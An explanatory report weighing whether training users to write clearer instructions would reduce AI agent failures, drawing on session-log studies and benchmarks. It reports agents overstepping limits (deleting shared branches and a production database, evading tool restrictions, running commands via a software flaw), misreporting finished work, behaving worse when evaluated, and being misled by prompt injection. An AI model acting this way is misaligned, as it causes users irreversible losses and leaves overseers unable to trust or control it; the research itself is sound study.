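# Can training users to write better instructions reduce AI agent failures?

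## Agents, instructions and the case for training users

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, whereas a chatbot only answers. Users tell agents what to do by writing instructions in ordinary language. Many instructions are underspecified, meaning that the goal, the target, the needed context or the limits are missing or ambiguous. The agent then has to ask or guess, and if it guesses wrong, it can delete a file or send a message against the user's wishes. An employer who gives agents to staff can try to prevent this by teaching them to write better instructions. Whether this training is worthwhile depends partly on how agents work.

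*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) lists properties that set agents apart from chatbots. The user and the software divide the decisions, the software acts through tools and works in many steps, and the user has to supervise and sometimes repair its work. An early misunderstanding can grow over many steps.

### How an agent works

Suppose a programmer types "clean up the old branches" while working in a repository, which holds a project's code and its history. A branch is a separate line of work where someone can try a change without disturbing the main version. Branches pile up over time, and many exist both on the programmer's laptop and on a server that the whole team shares.

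The model and the harness, which is the software around the model, handle the request. According to the glossary of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the harness supplies file access, command execution, permission checks, memory and the loop that chains actions together. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes nearly the same cycle for its own agent, Claude Code.

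The harness first assembles one long text for the model, and the programmer's five words are a small part of it. The system prompt comes before them and contains standing instructions that the developer or employer writes once for every task. The harness also adds descriptions of the available tools and, in Codex, notes on which folders the agent may write to and which folder it is working in. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. Here the first output is probably a request to run a command that lists the branches. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, runs the command and appends the result to the text. It sends the longer text back to the model, which produces the next request, perhaps to run a command that deletes every branch nobody has changed since the spring. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with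 no tool request, such as a report that fourteen branches have been deleted. That last message can also be a question to the user, as Bolin points out, but the loop works just as well without one.

The model has only this text to work from. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the document that sets out how the company's models should behave, acknowledges that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely has full information about the user's situation or intent. If the programmer was thinking of the branches on the laptop, the text doesn't show it.

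Some mistakes are also easier to reverse than others. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo an edit. These copies cannot reverse actions on remote systems, such as deleting a branch from the shared server. A colleague who still has a copy of the branch can restore it, provided someone notices in time.

The example is close to a real case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident, adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to select some of them and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the local copies. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes deleting stale branches among the tasks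 it uses to test how coding agents handle underspecified requests.

### The parts of an instruction

A colleague would probably understand "clean up the old branches", or would ask what it meant. The agent needs more of the necessary information in writing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), another test built on incomplete requests, divides this information into goal, context and constraints. The goal is the final state the user wants, including what counts as complete. Context covers the things the task concerns and the information the agent needs to carry it out. Constraints limit how the agent may do the task by specifying which actions are permitted, which approvals it must obtain and what it must preserve.

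Huang and colleagues treat the target, the exact thing to act on, as part of context, while Ji and colleagues list it separately. Ji and colleagues start from a United States standard for access control, under which a system must identify the action, the object and the environment before it authorises anything. The separate heading is useful to someone designing a course because a user can often name the target in a few words, and because in Anthropic's case it was unclear which copies the user meant.

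With all four parts filled in, the request might read:

> I want my branch list to show only unfinished work. In the web-shop repository, delete the finished branches on my laptop. A branch is finished once GitHub shows its pull request as merged. Keep every branch whose name starts with "release", and change nothing on the shared server. Before you delete anything, show me the list of branches you plan to delete and wait for my answer.

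The first sentence gives the goal and the second gives the target. The sentence about pull requests, which are formal proposals to add a branch's changes to the main version, gives the agent context on how this team recognises finished work. The rest sets constraints. The longer version omits the word "old" because the programmer never cared about age. A branch that nobody has touched for six months may hold unfinished work, while one that the team merged yesterday can be deleted. Writing the longer version made the programmer notice this, which may be as useful as anything the agent gets from it.

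It also took about sixty words instead of five, and the companies that make agents do not ask for that much every time. OpenAI's *Best practices* for Codex recommends giving a goal, context, constraints and a test for when the task is done, but adds that an imperfect prompt often works well and that clarity matters most in large projects or when the stakes are high. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking* reports that OpenAI's guide for ordinary users makes the building blocks of a prompt optional and advises people to start small. Anthropic likewise tells users to begin with what they want and refine it as they go. This advice is sensible when a poor first attempt only means trying again, but it is poor advice for deletions on a shared server. A course would therefore have to teach people when to write detailed instructions as well as how to write them.

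### Who gives the instructions

The programmer need not write all of this each time. The rule about release branches applies to the whole team every day, so somebody else could write it down once. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, which sets out the company's intentions for its models, distinguishes between Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its models, and end users. In a workplace it is more useful to distinguish between the developer who builds the agent, the employer who supplies it to staff, and the end user who types the request. OpenAI and Anthropic train the models and build the harness for their own coding agents, so there the developer controls both.

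| | Instructions they write | What else they control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The basic system prompt and the tool descriptions | The model's training, the tools, the default permissions, whether the agent has a way to ask questions |
| Employer | Standing rules for a team or project | Organisation-wide permissions, which repositories and passwords the agent can reach, staff training |
| End user | The instruction for the task at hand | Personal settings within the employer's policy, approvals, answers to questions, interruptions |

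These instructions do not have equal weight. According to Bolin, Codex prioritizes system messages, then developer messages, then user messages, and last the model's own earlier output. OpenAI intends its models to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict, but says they do not yet do so perfectly. A standing rule is only text, so the model might not follow it, but the harness enforces a permission setting by refusing the command, whatever the model has produced. A permission setting is therefore a system-level control, meaning a safeguard in the model, harness or environment that works whatever the user writes.

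A developer can change these controls for many users at once without training them. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans would start in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. The mode stayed optional for enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review it.

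### The case for training, and the case against

An employer can start training users next week without the developer's cooperation or access to the model, and the habit of naming the target remains useful if the firm switches to another agent. Ji and colleagues call naming the exact resource "the cheapest lever a user controls", though they also want changes to models, harnesses and operating systems.

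The stronger argument for training users is that only they know what they meant. Only the programmer knows which branches the request was about, and a more capable model cannot recover that intention if nothing it can read reveals it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, observe that the people who delegate work to agents define the task, grant the authority and bear the consequences. They have every reason to get the instruction right, but some may not know what to mention. Shome and colleagues watched first-time agent users, most of them frequent chatbot users, and saw that their idea of what an agent could do often did not match the product. Training could narrow that gap. Huang and colleagues note that users may lack either the knowledge or the time to specify a task fully. Training can teach them that branches exist in two places, but it cannot give them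 more time.

One argument against training is that people forget what they learn. The benefit of a course depends on retention, the share of the gain that remains at a later test. Even a programmer who remembers the whole course may still write a five-word instruction when tired or in a hurry.

Agents also disobey clear instructions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied records of real sessions and found cases where programmers had plainly stated a limit and the agent broke it. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of whether coding agents follow written rules, documents the same kind of failure. Training users to write more clearly would do little to prevent these instruction-following failures, because the instructions were already clear.

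The programmer doesn't have to give the agent all the necessary knowledge in the first message. An agent that asks whether to delete the server copies too can get the missing fact from a user with no training. Such clarification requests greatly weaken the argument from knowledge, provided that the agent asks at the right moment and the user can answer. How often agents ask depends on the model and the harness, which the developer builds. Also, a programmer who never finds out that the server branches are gone can't learn from the loss, and Mittal and colleagues add that users are badly placed to notice many failures.

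Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different failures, and each can be right about the ones it has in mind. An employer can't redesign Claude Code, so it has to choose between spending staff time on a course and an administrator's time on permissions, though it can do some of both.

### Why phishing training is the usual comparison

Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to trick the reader into giving up a password, opening a harmful file or paying a false invoice. Many employers train staff to recognise them. In embedded phishing training, a common form, the employer sends a simulated phishing email and shows a short lesson to anyone who falls for it.

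Training users to write better instructions for agents resembles training them to spot phishing. In both cases, employers ask ordinary users to prevent failures in a system they did not design, while focusing on another job. Both kinds of training compete for budget with technical measures: mail filters for phishing, and permissions and better defaults for agents. One careless moment can also undo a long period of care in either case. Researchers have tested phishing training on employees at work, with mixed results, so it offers evidence about a problem that newer courses in instruction-writing share.

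The comparison with phishing training is imperfect. Two differences favour instruction training. Phishers adapt to what employees have learned, whereas nobody in the branch example is trying to deceive the user. People who work with agents also get far more practice, because they write instructions all day, while phishing emails arrive unpredictably among hundreds of honest ones. On the other hand, writing a good instruction is harder than leaving a suspicious email alone, and even a perfectly trained user still depends on the agent to follow the instruction.

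### Questions for a decision-maker

It makes little sense to ask how well a training course works before knowing which agent failures it could prevent.

1. How many of the failures that worry the organisation began with a gap in the instruction, and how many happened although the instruction was clear?
2. What would an instruction have to contain to close those gaps?
3. Do users differ enough in skill for training to have something to work on, and does the difference affect results?
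4. When researchers trained people to write instructions, what improved, how long did it last, and was there any transfer, that is, an effect on real outcomes and not only on the trained exercise?
5. What can an employer learn from the experience with phishing training?
6. Would changes to the model, the harness or the permissions prevent more failures for the same money?
7. Who answers for the damage when an agent fails, and does having trained the user alter that?
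8. How large an effect should the organisation expect, and how could it test for one?
9. Given the answers, whom should it train, in what, and what should it fix first?

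## Which failures a better instruction could have prevented

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy up, and the agent deletes branches on the shared server. The programmer may have typed only "clean up the old branches", in which case one more sentence might have prevented the loss. Or the agent may have deleted them even though the programmer wrote "change nothing on the shared server", or because it read a file in which an outsider had hidden an order to delete them. The loss looks the same in all three cases, but training users to write better instructions would address only the first.

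For each failure, a reviewer can check whether everything the model was given to read, including standing rules, covered the point the agent got wrong. If it did, the failure is one of instruction following. If it didn't, the reviewer should ask whether the user knew the missing fact and could have written it down. If so, a writing course might have helped. Often the record won't show why the agent acted as it did, and the reviewer should then mark the cause as unknown.

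### Counting failures in real sessions

To sort failures by cause, Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, a session being one conversation between a programmer and a coding agent. Of these, 14,789 were chat histories that programmers had saved with a tool called SpecStory and put in public repositories. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs from programmers who had opted in. About 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor, where the programmer typically works closely with the agent. The other 8,300 or so took place on the command line, where users tend to hand over broader tasks.

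GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read each session as a whole and recorded an episode, with supporting quotations, wherever the user corrected the agent or pushed back. This produced 29,896 records, many of them unsound. The model had sometimes flagged behaviour the user never objected to, or marked work as skipped when it may have happened outside the log. A second pass by the same model removed the unsupported records, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts then read 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

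The model also labelled what went wrong in each episode, why, how much damage followed and whether anyone fixed it. To check the labels, two researchers labelled 100 episodes by hand and agreed on a correct answer for each. The model's label for the cause matched theirs 72% of the time. Before discussing their differences, the two researchers had agreed with each other on only 65% of causes, so people also find causes hard to identify from a chat log. The researchers had instructed the model to choose "cannot determine" when the evidence was weak.

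| Cause of the episode | All (%) | Editor (%) | Command line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure: the agent did not follow a clear instruction | 36.49 | 29.96 | 48.50 |
| Cannot determine | 26.85 | 28.97 | 22.94 |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.36 | 17.65 | 11.15 |
| Premature action: the agent acted before checking the state of the project | 11.11 | 11.94 | 9.58 |
| Scope overreach: the agent did more than the user asked | 9.47 | 10.65 | 7.29 |
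| Context loss: the agent dropped something settled earlier in the session | 4.30 | 4.37 | 4.18 |
| Default-driven override: the agent's usual practice won over a stated preference | 2.44 | 2.63 | 2.10 |

The columns add up to about 106% because 6% of episodes have two causes.

Agents ignoring clear instructions account for more than twice as many episodes as gaps in the instructions, and more than four times as many on the command line. Some kept asking for confirmation after the user had told them to stop. Another was asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column and expanded it into a full migration.

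The gaps in instructions are often small. One developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. They had apparently expected buttons, and a few more words in the request would have made that clear. Agents misread what the user wanted in 27% of all episodes. However, the model traced only 44% of those misreadings to a gap in the instruction, and agents can also misunderstand a request that was clear enough.

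Users had fewer failures per message on the command line (0.051) than in an editor (0.132), but a larger share of the command-line failures involved a broken rule. The interface may not explain these differences, since the two groups also used different agents for different tasks. Still, an employer whose staff mostly delegate from the command line should expect a smaller share of failures to come from the staff's instructions.

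### How large the preventable share could be

The 15% in the table counts only episodes in which the log pointed to a gap. Some of the undeterminable episodes presumably began with one too. If they divide among the causes in the same proportions as the rest, one can leave them out and take the share of what remains:

15.36 ÷ (100 − 26.85) = 0.21, or 21%.

If every undeterminable episode was really an instruction gap, the two shares add up:

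15.36 + 26.85 = 42.21, or about 42%.

The same arithmetic for the two settings gives lower figures on the command line throughout.

| Assumption about the undeterminable episodes | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None began with an instruction gap | 15% | 18% | 11% |
| They divide like the rest | 21% | 25% | 14% |
| All began with an instruction gap | 42% | 47% | 34% |

The 42% is very probably too high. The episodes whose cause the model could not determine are concentrated in two kinds of failure, faulty code and false reports of the agent's own work, and they make up about half of each kind. An agent rarely introduces a bug, or announces success when the feature still fails, because the user left something out. The 21% may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

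None of the three figures is a strict upper limit, however, partly because some episodes may be mislabelled. If a tenth of the episodes labelled as instruction-following failures were really gaps, the preventable share would rise by 3.6 percentage points, and errors in the other direction would lower it. Tang and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, label the same episodes, and its labels for the cause matched the first model's only 60% of the time.

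One of the published examples shows why the labels are so uncertain. A developer wanted help setting up login without passwords, and the agent repeatedly made configuration changes that recreated, or risked recreating, the app's store of user accounts. The developer lost existing user data. GPT-5.4 labelled this an instruction-following failure, but it described a limit that the agent should have inferred once the loss became visible, and the quoted messages begin after the damage. A first message that included "never delete or recreate the user accounts" might have prevented the loss, though the agent might also have ignored it.

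A fuller instruction could also have stopped some failures that the table lists under other causes. In one session, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the document's format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. "Just explain, don't edit anything" might have been enough. Scope overreach and premature action together could raise the preventable share by as much as 20.6 points if a written limit would have stopped every case. That is unlikely, because agents don't always follow limits. Violations of stated limits were the most common failure in the study, at 38% of episodes, so some cases of overreach would have become instruction-following failures instead.

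Other considerations lower the estimate. When an incomplete instruction is only one of two causes, the episode may still go wrong after the user completes the instruction. Programmers also often refine their requests and change direction as they see what the agent produces. A user who realizes that a page needs buttons only after seeing the first version could not have asked for them at the start, however good the training.

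The sample may also be unrepresentative, because people who publish their sessions tend to be early adopters. A workforce with less practice might leave more gaps in its instructions. The method counts a failure only when the user objects, so it misses invisible failures, where the user does not notice or object and the exchange looks successful, and cases where the programmer silently repaired the code. Tang and colleagues expect broken rules to provoke complaints more reliably than small coding errors do, which would inflate the share of instruction-following failures.

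A reasonable starting estimate is that better instructions could have prevented 15% to 21% of agent failures in coding work, and about 15% or less in command-line use. This estimate is a judgement made after the fact, and testing it would take experiments that vary the instruction and keep the task the same.

### Damage and change over time

In 90.50% of the episodes, the user lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 of the 16,118 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. The severity labels were 64% accurate, lower than the cause labels, but Claude Opus 4.8 also found very few hard-to-reverse cases when it repeated the analysis on 500 sessions.

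In most of those 11 episodes, the agent crossed an explicit limit on its permissions. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted work that nobody had saved to it. Eleven cases are too few to settle much, but they offer little support for a writing course if an employer worries mainly about rare, irreversible losses. Damaging episodes affected the wider project more often on the command line than in editors (31% against 13%), and the same was true of outside systems (8% against 2%).

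The low damage figures also depend on users keeping watch. The log showed a fix in 1,504 episodes, and in 91% of them the agent made it only after the user complained. Tang and colleagues doubt this will continue as agents work longer in the background. A user who returns after an hour can't interrupt the wrong command, so a gap in the instruction that takes one correction to fix today might take more to fix then.

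The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty code made up a shrinking share of those episodes, while broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share. Tang and colleagues tracked these symptoms over time but not their causes, so it is unclear whether instruction gaps are becoming rarer. The symptom closest to an instruction gap, misreading what the user wanted, showed no significant trend in editors or on the command line.

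Failures also tended to recur within a repository. After a session with at least one episode, the next session had a 52% chance of containing another, compared with 34% after a session without one. The user's writing habits could explain this, in which case training might help, but a difficult project could explain it just as well.

### What users report, and what they do about it

Coding logs record what happened in a session but not how users judge it. Mittal and colleagues gathered 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities where people discuss AI agents. They first listed failures by reading posts themselves, then used a model to search for kinds they had missed. This produced MANDATE, a taxonomy of 23 failure categories in seven groups. They excluded outages and tasks that were too hard for the agent because they wanted to study how agents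 handle delegated work.

A classifier built on GPT-5.1 found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. Measured against human readers, it was correct on 95% of the failures it reported but missed about a third of those the readers found.

In the largest group of failures (29.0%), agents keep running without progress, waste resources or stop too early. In another 26.8%, agents depart from the user's instructions or an agreed plan, and about half of these failures violate an explicit instruction. Agents give false accounts of actions, tools, files or sources in 17.3% of failures and misjudge the limits of their authority in 15.7%. The remaining groups are poor social conduct such as flattery and overconfidence (6.8%), exposure of information (2.5%) and passing a check without doing what the user needed (1.9%).

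MANDATE sorts failures by what the agent did, so it has no category for underspecified instructions and doesn't provide a second estimate to compare with the 15%. Better instructions might have prevented some of the failures in which agents took on work outside the task (7.5% of all failures) or took a consequential step without asking (4.2%). In both categories, the user may not have stated the limit, or the agent may have ignored it.

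The shares also don't measure how often failures happen, because people post about what annoyed or astonished them. Mittal and colleagues therefore surveyed 73 experienced agent users, nearly half of them software engineers. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. The ranking of failures on Reddit was unrelated to their ranking by how many participants had experienced them.

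Among participants who had experienced the failure, the most common longer-term remedy was to change the instruction, at 36% of the remedies they described. One participant became "very explicit about scope boundaries" after an agent had done too much, and began to review every change before accepting it. Another now sets limits on time and the number of attempts. The 36% includes changes to system prompts, which an employer could make once for everybody.

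This finding can support either side of the argument about training. Users already use the remedy that a course would teach, which suggests they would see the point of a course. It also suggests that experienced users teach themselves part of the content, leaving less for a course to add. Mittal and colleagues did not test whether the new instructions worked. Participants chose other remedies for some failures, such as changing permissions when an agent had overstepped its authority and checking manually when it had given a false account.

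Participants generally expected the failures they rated as more severe to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). They rated bypassed security controls, consequential steps taken without asking and false reports of completed actions as both severe and hard to notice. Unfamiliarity may explain part of this pattern, because people who had never encountered a failure tended to rate it as both more severe and harder to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category. Even so, an employer who judges a training course by the number of complaints is likely to miss some of the most severe failures.

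Departures from instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of the failures reported on Reddit over the 18 months that Mittal and colleagues covered, but the share of broken constraints rose in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. Both are shares of a changing total, and the Reddit share could have fallen simply because people posted more about agents that keep running without making progress. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and that users responded by delegating larger tasks. Neither trend is a sound basis for deciding whether to train users.

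### Failures that wording hardly reaches

False reports of completed work appear in 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues counted. A user can ask for proof, but the agent writes that too, so it can also be false. In one session, a developer explicitly asked for an item-by-item check that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place. The developer's next message contained a database error showing that a column the feature needed did not exist.

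In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that investigates AI behaviour, and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted a test that it failed to convert. The 2% does not contradict the 23% of episodes, because it is a share of sessions and covers only severe cases. Some of the sessions come from SWE-chat, which Tang and colleagues also used, so the two findings are not fully independent. A course could teach users to inspect the agent's work, a useful skill but a different one from writing the request.

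Agents can also fail because of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in a web page, email or file and the model mistakes it for an instruction. This can happen even when the user's own instruction is flawless. The user can add a warning to ignore instructions found in documents, but the model still has to weigh that warning against the attacker's text. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Mittal and colleagues have a category for these attacks, so the percentages above don't measure how common they are.

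Agents also work around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude. Claude got past a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified.

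A plain instruction not to submit anything on a live site might have stopped an agent from wrongly submitting a form. A further written limit seems less likely to have stopped an agent that was already evading a limit in its own tool, because the same model would have had to obey it. In a separate assessment of more serious incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic made it clearer to the model that it was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, though Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

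Agents may also behave worse in tests than at work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right safety decision less often in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Some of Anthropic's cases come from evaluations, so they show that workarounds occur but are a poor guide to how often employees would encounter them. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, a fix that did not depend on how anyone worded an instruction.

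## What an instruction needs to contain

Experiments can show what an agent would have done with a fuller request, which session logs can't. In 2026, two groups published large experiments in which they gave agents the same tasks many times and varied the information they provided. A course designer can use the results to decide what to teach first.

### What agents do when a part is missing

Huang and colleagues built AM-Bench from 48 practical tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder, transcribing a recording and reporting on access logs. For each task they prepared a complete version and six incomplete ones, each with the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing. One complete request was to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal was a request for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the one with no goal contained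 only the file's location and some restrictions.

They ran all seven versions three times on each of 20 systems, which paired five models with four harnesses, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. A program then checked each run for completion (the agent delivered the required result by the required steps) and compliance (it broke none of the task's constraints). Many of those constraints forbade opening confidential material. A run succeeded only if it passed both checks.

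| What was wrong with the request | Completed (%) | Complied (%) | Succeeded (%) | Agent asked a question (%) | Estimated success with answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
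| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Agents that weren't given a clear goal or context usually failed to finish. That wastes time, but the user can see that the work isn't done. Agents that weren't given the constraints finished as often as agents with a complete request, but nearly all of them did something the complete request prohibited.

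A user who reads only the finished work may not be able to tell that the agent broke the rules. On the access-log task, one DeepSeek model ran twelve times on two harnesses, with either complete or ambiguous constraints, and wrote the same report every time. It broke the access rules in five of those runs.

Unclear context also made the work more expensive. Agents used about 174,000 tokens (the units of text providers usually charge for) per run, compared with 107,000 when the request was complete. Huang and colleagues think the agents probably used the extra tokens to search for the right files and compare candidates.

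### How far to trust these figures

The drop in compliance from 98.7% to 4.7% overstates the effect of merely forgetting to state a limit, though it looks like the strongest argument for teaching people to state them. The program scored every run against the complete task, including rules the agent hadn't been told. The version without constraints also changed more than the user's words. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete version described one tool as exposing "protected credentials" and said the agent didn't need it. The version without constraints offered the same tool as "the complete validation packet for this task", and the request told the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful, so an agent that opened the packet was doing more or less what the user suggested.

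In an ordinary workplace, the tool would still carry its warning when a user forgot to repeat it, so forgetting probably has a smaller effect there. Even the version with ambiguous constraints, which kept a ban on clearly secret material, made the restricted tools sound useful, so its 46.6% compliance rate isn't a clean estimate either.

The results for missing goals need similar caution. An agent that wrote a good summary of the file would still fail, because the hidden goal was a line count. Few users would leave out the goal so completely, and the experiment doesn't measure how often they do.

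Nearly a quarter of the runs with a complete request also failed. In almost all of these failures, the agent obeyed the constraints but didn't finish the task, and a five-minute time limit explains only a few of them. Even if a course had taught everyone to write perfect instructions, these systems would still have succeeded only about 76% of the time on these tasks.

The effect of a good instruction also depends on the system that receives it. Averaged over the four harnesses, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 82% of runs with a complete request and 14% with an incomplete one. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in 65% and 20%, respectively. An employer who measures the benefit of better instructions on one agent can't assume it will be the same on another.

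### Which gaps an agent's questions could close

Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked something with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the system's success rate with the complete request. Averaging over all runs gives the last column of the table.

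Answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Agents asked a question in 32% of the runs without a goal and in 5% of the runs without constraints. The difference makes sense, because an agent can carry on without knowing about a restriction but not without knowing what to produce.

The estimate is optimistic in assuming that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as if it had known it all from the start. It doesn't count rules the agent broke before asking. It also covers only the questions these agents asked, and a developer can make an agent ask more often.

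The estimate suggests that a course should spend more time on limits than on goals. The agent may ask for a missing goal, or the user will notice the poor result, but the agent is less likely to ask about a missing limit. Huang and colleagues advise users who are short of time to state the constraints first, then the required result, then the inputs. They derived this order from their results and did not test whether people who follow it do better.

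### Naming the target

Ji and colleagues focused on operations work, where agents change the systems that keep software running. Their test, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 tasks, such as rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental firms. An agent that was reportedly working on a test environment deleted the company's production database and its backups.

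Each instruction had 32 versions, for a total of 2,208. The versions combined four levels of clarity about the action, four about the target, and two settings for how far the consequences would reach. The clearest description of the target named one exact object, while the vaguest was a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several candidates. Everything else about the task stayed the same.

The agents worked in sealed environments and did not need permission for individual commands. A program compared the state of each environment before and after the run. It recorded a safe success if the agent made only the intended change, and a violation if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

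| What varied in the instruction | Safe success, clearest or most contained version (%) | Safe success, vaguest or most far-reaching version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 67.9 | 8.6 |
| The action | 50.9 | 29.4 |
| The reach of the consequences | 42.4 | 43.0 |

These percentages cover only runs in which the agent acted. Each row averages over the other two features, so the 67.9% for a named target includes many instructions that were vague about the action. Agents that acted changed a wrong object 75.1% of the time when the instruction was vaguest about the target, compared with 9.6% when it named the target.

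Agents held back a little more when they couldn't identify the target. They acted in 70.9% of runs with a named target and 59.5% of runs with the vaguest description. Multiplying these rates by the rates of safe success when agents acted gives the share of all runs that ended in safe success, which fell from about 48% to 5%.

Agents could often work out a loosely worded action if they knew which object it applied to. But when the object was unclear, as with "the old one" when several branches might fit, they tended to pick a plausible candidate from what they could see.

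Agents acted almost as often when there were signs that the action would affect a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when the consequences were contained (65.5%). Mentioning that a server is in production is therefore unlikely to make an agent more careful. The comparison did not test explicit constraints, such as "Do not change the production server."

AM-Bench's agents still complied in about 92% of runs when the context was unclear, so a missing target seems less dangerous there than in UnderSpecBench. Most of the difference comes from the scoring. An agent that used the wrong sales file in AM-Bench would fail the task but wouldn't necessarily break a rule. UnderSpecBench's scoring program counted it as a violation when an agent deleted or changed the wrong thing. Naming the target therefore matters most when the task changes or deletes something.

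### Differences between systems

The abstract of Ji and colleagues' paper gives an overall violation rate of 55.8% to 67.8% "of runs", but the introduction applies that range only to runs in which the agent acted. The detailed results support the introduction. The five systems committed a violation in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

| Harness and model | Safe success (% of all runs) | Violation (% of all runs) | Asked a question (% of all runs) |
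|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 |

DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most violations because it acted in 83% of its runs and almost never asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, but its violation rate was nearly the same in both.

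How often agents went beyond the authorised scope also varied with the kind of system they were changing. They did so in 14.4% of runs involving issue trackers and similar tools, 16.0% for release pipelines, 37.6% for software dependencies, 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. Ji and colleagues treat the last figure as a rough indication.

Ji and colleagues attribute the increase to the shared mechanisms behind these systems. Changing a routing rule can redirect traffic for services that the user never mentioned, whereas closing the wrong issue affects only that issue. If an employer can train only some staff, it makes sense to start with those who let agents change live systems, though Ji and colleagues also recommend keeping human approval for that work.

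Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and UnderSpecBench did not include the strongest models available in 2026. A stronger model might search more thoroughly or ask at better moments, so the exact percentages may not apply to it.

### When the agent already has the rule

Agents sometimes break rules that they have read, so these experiments are not enough reason for a course to recommend stating everything. *Harness-IF* gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 explicit rules, and checked the rules one by one. Individual models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules, and together they broke about 22%.

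All 12 models did worse on rules that opposed their usual behavior, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. The researchers identified much of this behavior by observing the models on the same tasks without the rule. This is a problem for training users to write instructions, because a rule is most useful when the agent would otherwise do something else. The models broke prohibitions and upper limits 20.8% of the time, slightly less often than requirements and lower limits (23.8%), so rewording "do not" as "do" seems unlikely to solve the problem.

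An AI judge took part in 87% of these verdicts, and when the researchers tried a different judge, the two agreed on only 62% of a small sample, so the level of compliance is uncertain. The difference between habitual and unfamiliar behaviour is more certain, because it also appeared for every model among the verdicts that needed no AI judge.

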